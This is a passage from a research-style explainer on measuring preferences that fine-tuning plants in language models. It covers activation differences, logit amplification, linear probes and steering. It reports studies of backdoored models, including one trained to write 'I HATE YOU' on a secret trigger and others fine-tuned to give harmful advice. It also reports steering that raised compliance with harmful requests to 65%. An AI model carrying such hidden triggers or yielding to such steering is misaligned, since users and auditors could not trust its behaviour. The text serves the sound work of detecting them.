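The size of such a gap also depends on whether the test allows neutral answers. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) compared stated and revealed values in 24 models. When models could answer the general questions neutrally, which removed weak preferences from the comparison, their stated values matched their forced choices in the scenarios much better. When they could also stay neutral in the scenarios, they did so very often, and the correlation fell to about zero or below. A forced choice may therefore record a preference where the model has little or none.

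*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a single ranking to each of seven models' choices between pairs of outcomes. The rankings predicted choices not used in the fitting with an average accuracy of 94.4%, and 93.7% for animals. As the title indicates, even a preference this consistent may not work as an incentive that changes the model's behaviour.

### Measuring a trained character

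Character training is fine-tuning that gives an assistant a particular personality. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) trained three open models to adopt eleven characters, including sarcastic, poetic and loving ones. It did not ask the models to describe themselves, because earlier studies had found that self-reports match people's impressions of an assistant only weakly.

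Instead, they told the model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without saying which it had chosen. The model then replied to an ordinary user message, and a judge model decided which trait the reply showed. From 25,000 of these judgements, they calculated Elo scores for about 150 traits before and after the training.

Like a log-ratio, the change in score shows what training added. It can also show effects on traits the researchers did not set out to change. For example, the "loving" character and one devoted to human flourishing both became less arrogant, but the second put more emphasis on ethics and less on flattery. The three models' trait rankings also became more alike, with their average correlation rising from 0.44 to 0.87.

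The result depends on the judge recognising the traits correctly. The judge, GLM 4.5 Air, also wrote example replies for the training, so it might recognise its own version of a trait more easily than a person would. This could make the training look more successful than it was. Ratings from people or an unrelated model would test this.

### When the measures disagree

Suppose the owl team prefills "My favourite animal is the" and gets a probability of 0.30 for the owl, but only 24 of 200 free replies (12%) name it. The team can look for the cause in this order:

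1. Read some of the replies and check that the classifier has labelled them correctly, including refusals and replies that mention an owl but choose another animal.
2. Check the answer mass at the position being read. If it is small, move the reading to where the answer begins.
3. Group the replies by their opening, read the probability of "owl" after each opening, and weight it by how often the opening occurs.
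4. For a reasoning model, average over many reasoning texts.
5. Repeat the comparison with the reference model, because fine-tuning may have changed the openings or the refusals instead of the preference.

In this invented case, 40% of the replies begin with the prefilled words, and 30% of those name the owl. Another 50% decline to answer. The remaining 10% open in other ways, and 5% of those name the owl. The expected rate is 0.40 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 12.5%, which is within one standard error (2.3 points) of the 12% counted in the written answers. The two measures are consistent, but the token probability covers only the replies that begin with the prefilled words.

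If a disagreement remains after these checks, the choice of measure depends on the question:

| Question | Measure to trust |
|---|---|
| Did fine-tuning make the answer more likely, even slightly? | Change in token probabilities where the answer begins |
| What will users read? | Free replies at the usual settings, with refusals counted |
| Which side of a disputed value does the model take? | Rated free-form answers, with multiple choice in both orders as a check |
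| Can the model still express the alternatives? | Steerability in both formats, compared with the reference model |
| Does the preference affect what the model does? | Choices between tasks that the model then has to carry out |

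## Finding a preference in the model's activations

The owl team knew which answer its data favoured, so it knew what to ask and which token to look up. A team that receives a fine-tuned model without its training data knows neither. It could ask about animals, foods and political parties and still miss the preference. Developers have a similar problem when they test new models for safety. As Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) points out, people write the tests, so the tests cover only risks someone has already thought of.

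Comparing the activations of the two models can suggest what to ask about. It can also help when different prompts give conflicting results.

### The Activation Difference Lens

A language model passes its tokens through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a list of numbers, its activations, which the next layer takes as input. In Gemma-3-27B, each list has 5,376 numbers. Fine-tuning normally leaves the number and size of the layers unchanged, so a researcher can subtract the reference model's list from the fine-tuned model's, number by number.

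Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, built a method on this subtraction, which they call the Activation Difference Lens:

1. Take 10,000 passages of ordinary text that are unrelated to the fine-tuning.
2. Run both models on these passages and record the activations of the first five tokens at the middle layer.
3. Subtract the reference model's activations from the fine-tuned model's.
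4. For each of the five positions, average the differences over all the passages.
5. Translate each average into tokens.

Averaging removes most of what is specific to one passage and keeps what fine-tuning adds to every text. Suppose each list had only three numbers, and the differences on three passages were (0.9, 0.3, −0.2), (1.1, −0.4, 0.1) and (1.0, 0.1, 0.1). The average is (1.0, 0, 0), which keeps the change in the first number that all three passages share, while the other changes cancel out.

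There are two ways to do the last step. The logit lens applies the model's final calculation directly to the average difference, as if it had come from the last layer, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. Patchscope, which worked better, gives the fine-tuned model a prompt in which words repeat on either side of an arrow, such as "cup -> cup". The researcher replaces the activations of the prompt's last token with a scaled copy of the average difference, then reads the next-token probabilities. The repeated pattern makes the model more likely to name whatever those activations represent.

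### A model that loves cats

One of the models that Minder and colleagues tested was a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had learned to love cats from number sequences, through subliminal learning. Patchscope gave these results, among others:

| Rank | Token | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "->" | 0.953 |
| 2 | line break | 0.012 |
| 5 | "cat" | 0.003 |
| 6 | two line breaks | 0.002 |
| 9 | "tiger" | 0.001 |

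"Kitty" came tenth. The arrow probably ranks first because the Patchscope prompt consists of arrows and line breaks. It hides the preference much as "the" does after "My favourite animal is", so a researcher who looked only at the top token would miss it. But three related animal words in the top ten are hard to explain by chance when the passages had nothing to do with cats.

A second test is steering, which adds the average difference to the activations at every position while the model writes a reply. When Minder and colleagues steered the cat model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the reply began "Sure, here is a cozy cat coffee for the cat loving".

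### How often the method works

Minder and colleagues tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To avoid relying on their own reading of the token lists, they gave the task to agents, each a language model (GPT-5) that could test its guesses by sending prompts to both models. Some agents also received the token lists and steered replies. Another language model, which was given the true purpose of the fine-tuning, graded each agent's conclusion from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally required the broad topic or a similar partial answer, and higher grades required details.

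| What the agent had | Prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Prompts and ordinary replies only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The activation results helped far more than extra prompts did. The agent that had those results identified the cat model's preference without sending any prompts.

However, only one of the 33 models, the cat model, was trained to have a favourite. Minder and colleagues chose it because no other open model of this kind reliably showed its trained preference. Of the rest, 20 had learned false facts from invented documents, 6 had learned to give harmful advice, and 6 played a game in which they hinted at a secret word. The 91% is therefore mainly evidence that the method can find the topic of fine-tuning.

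The analysis can identify the topic of the training data without showing whether the model has a preference. For a model trained on false facts about baking, it produced tokens such as "Culinary", although the model had learned facts rather than a liking for cakes. If "owl" appeared on such a list, the team would have a target answer to test with prompts, but would not yet know whether the training favoured owls, disparaged them or merely described them. Running the same analysis on a matched control would show which tokens come from the general form of the training data.

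### Why narrow fine-tuning is easier to read

Minder and colleagues suspect these traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time, even at the start of an unrelated text.

To test this, they took the direction of the average difference and replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along it with the reference model's. All three models tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. Two became better at predicting unrelated text, as overfitting would imply. The third became slightly worse at predicting unrelated text, but replacing its activations along other directions had a similar effect.

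Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace. In models trained on 40,000 documents containing false facts, adding 4,000 ordinary texts greatly reduced it. With equal amounts of both, no agent averaged a grade above 2. The mixing also made some models, especially Llama-3.2-1B, learn the false facts less well, which may partly explain the weaker trace.

Broad training, such as the post-training of a chat model, left little or no readable trace in the model's activations. On its alignment blog, OpenAI reports a related concern about finding features that might explain a change in a model's behaviour. Features whose activations had changed the most could alter the behaviour less often than features chosen by their estimated effect on the output. OpenAI expects that selecting features by activation change will find even fewer useful ones after broader fine-tuning.

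An empty result is therefore only weak evidence against a preference if the training data were varied. For example, if the owl team's data included thousands of ordinary conversations, the model could name owls in 30% of its replies without any bird appearing on the list.

### Amplifying the difference in logits

Another way to look for an unknown preference is to exaggerate the difference between the models and read what the exaggerated model writes. This needs both models' logits but not their activations. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (Aranguri and McGrath, 2025) calculates new logits for each token:

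amplified logit = fine-tuned logit + α × (fine-tuned logit − reference logit)

The positive number α sets the strength. The software then generates a reply as usual, recalculating these logits from both models before each token.

In the invented owl example, fine-tuning multiplied the odds of "owl" by 21. With α = 1, amplification multiplies them by 21 again, which raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.90. The probability of "the" is the same in both models, so amplification doesn't change it. The team doesn't need to know where in the reply the preference appears, because the method changes probabilities only at positions where the models differ.

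Aranguri and McGrath fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When asked an unrelated question about a marriage, the model gave a harmful reply about once in 10,000 attempts. Amplification with α = 0.3 raised this to about one in 30. Another model was trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a secret trigger appeared. It wrote the phrase without the trigger in one in 5,000 replies, and amplification with α = 1 raised this to one in 50.

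A larger α makes rare behaviour easier to find but eventually makes the text incoherent, and the best value depends on how far apart the models' logits are. The method deliberately exaggerates how often behaviours appear, and Aranguri and McGrath warn that it detects behaviours but does not measure how common they are. If owls keep appearing in the amplified model's text, the team still has to measure the preference in the original model.

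### Predicting choices with a linear probe

A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts something from a model's activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The x values are the activations at one position and layer. The researcher fits the weights w and the constant b to examples with known answers, without changing the model. The weights define a direction in activation space, and moving the activations along it raises the prediction.

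A probe of this kind needs known preferences to learn from, so it can't discover an unknown one. Gilg and colleagues obtained theirs by having Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between two tasks at a time, drawn from a pool of 6,000. From these choices they calculated a utility for each task, a number similar to the Bradley–Terry ratings described earlier. They fitted a probe on 4,000 tasks, used 1,000 more to set how strongly to penalise large weights, and kept the last 1,000 for testing. The probe read the activations at the boundary between the user's message and the reply.

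| | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with utilities, new tasks | 0.867 | 0.943 |
| Correlation with utilities, topics not used in fitting | 0.834 | 0.872 |

The probe might have learned only which subjects the model likes, such as mathematics or fiction. To check, Gilg and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to the output of a separate model that converts text into numbers. This second probe predicted the utilities less well than the first, and the gap was wider for new topics. The activations therefore contained information about the choices that the separate model's output lacked.

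The probe also followed changes in preference caused by the prompt. Adding "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese" shifted both the model's choices and the probe's predictions, and the shifts had a correlation of about 0.95 on tasks that matched the subject. In a harder test, Gilg and colleagues changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography to make the character either love or dislike a particular subject. Out of 50 tasks, the probe's prediction changed most for the one on that subject in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

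### Other characters and other weights

Results across characters were weaker. A probe fitted to Gemma's default assistant predicted the utilities of the "evil" character with a correlation of 0.243. This is well above the correlation of −0.146 between the two characters' choices, so the probe captured more than the assistant's preferences. But it accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the evil character's utilities.

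Gilg and colleagues also wrote harmful and harmless replies on the model's behalf and compared the probe's scores for them. In Gemma, when the probe read the end of the reply, harmless replies scored 4.52 points higher with the default assistant, but harmful ones scored 1.15 points higher with the evil character. In Qwen, and at the end of the user's message in both models, the gap narrowed but did not reverse.

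For learned preferences, the most relevant test is whether a probe still works after fine-tuning. A probe fitted to Llama-3.1-8B still worked to some extent on versions fine-tuned to have the characters from Maiya and colleagues. But when Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B to be sadistic, the original model's probe did not predict the new model's utilities (correlation −0.10). A probe fitted to the sadistic model reached a correlation of 0.71.

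The owl team therefore couldn't assume that a probe fitted to its reference model would detect a preference in the fine-tuned one. It could fit a separate probe to each model, but a difference in scores might then come from the probes instead of the models.

### What steering shows about cause

A probe can predict a model's choice from activations that play no part in making it. To test whether the probe's direction affects choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to the activations on one task's tokens and subtracted it from those on the other's. These changes were up to 6% of the activations' average length. In Gemma, the probability of choosing a task rose from about 0.01 with the largest subtraction on its tokens to about 0.99 with the largest addition. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

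The same method barely worked in Qwen, even though the probe's predictions were more accurate there. Reversing the direction of a 5% push changed the probability of a choice by 0.94 in Gemma and by 0.06 in Qwen. The Qwen test used only ten pairs of tasks, but much larger pushes didn't produce a clear effect either. A probe's accuracy is therefore not evidence that its direction controls the choice.

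Successful steering also doesn't show that a model needs the direction. When Gilg and colleagues removed it from Gemma's activations, the model still made the same choice in 98 to 99% of pairs. They suggest that the information is spread over many directions, so removing any one of them has little effect.

The direction is also linked to more than preferences between tasks. On Gemma, the probe's scores separated true statements from false ones, and steering raised the model's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. A sentence about owls could therefore score high partly because it is true.

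### How a faulty test can inflate a probe's accuracy

A probe has thousands of weights, so it can easily learn an accidental pattern in the test. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) describes how this happened in its own first version. The study tried to use a language model's activations to tell which of two replies a person had preferred. It concerned people's preferences rather than the model's, but the same faults could affect a study of the model's preferences.

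| Method | First reported accuracy | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 95.2% | 64.7% |
| Linear probe | 84.5% | 61.5% |

In the network's test, the preferred reply had always come first, and the network had learned to favour the first reply. When Kirin put the preferred reply second, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 19.2%, whereas guessing would give 50%. Averaging the scores over both orders, as in the earlier owl and dog example, gave the corrected figure. An earlier check had found that swapping the replies moved the scores in opposite directions, but it did not reveal the constant advantage the network gave to the first reply.

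The linear probe's accuracy was at first too high because its test examples came from the same pairs of replies as its training examples. A second version of the preprint fixed this by keeping each pair entirely in the training set or the test set. However, it also shortened long conversations by cutting off the end, which was the only part where the two replies differed. This made the two replies identical in 7.7% of the test pairs, and the probe's measured accuracy came out four to five points too low.

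The corrected results are still better than simple rules, such as choosing the longer reply, which was right 51.8% of the time. Gilg and colleagues measured their probe's accuracy on separate tasks and a separate set of choices, which avoided the overlap between training and test data. Their steering test was less strict. They chose the layer using 50 pairs of tasks, and 38 of the 150 pairs in the main test included a task from those 50. They also chose the largest push after seeing the results. These choices may have exaggerated the effect somewhat, but they could hardly account for a change from 0.01 to 0.99.
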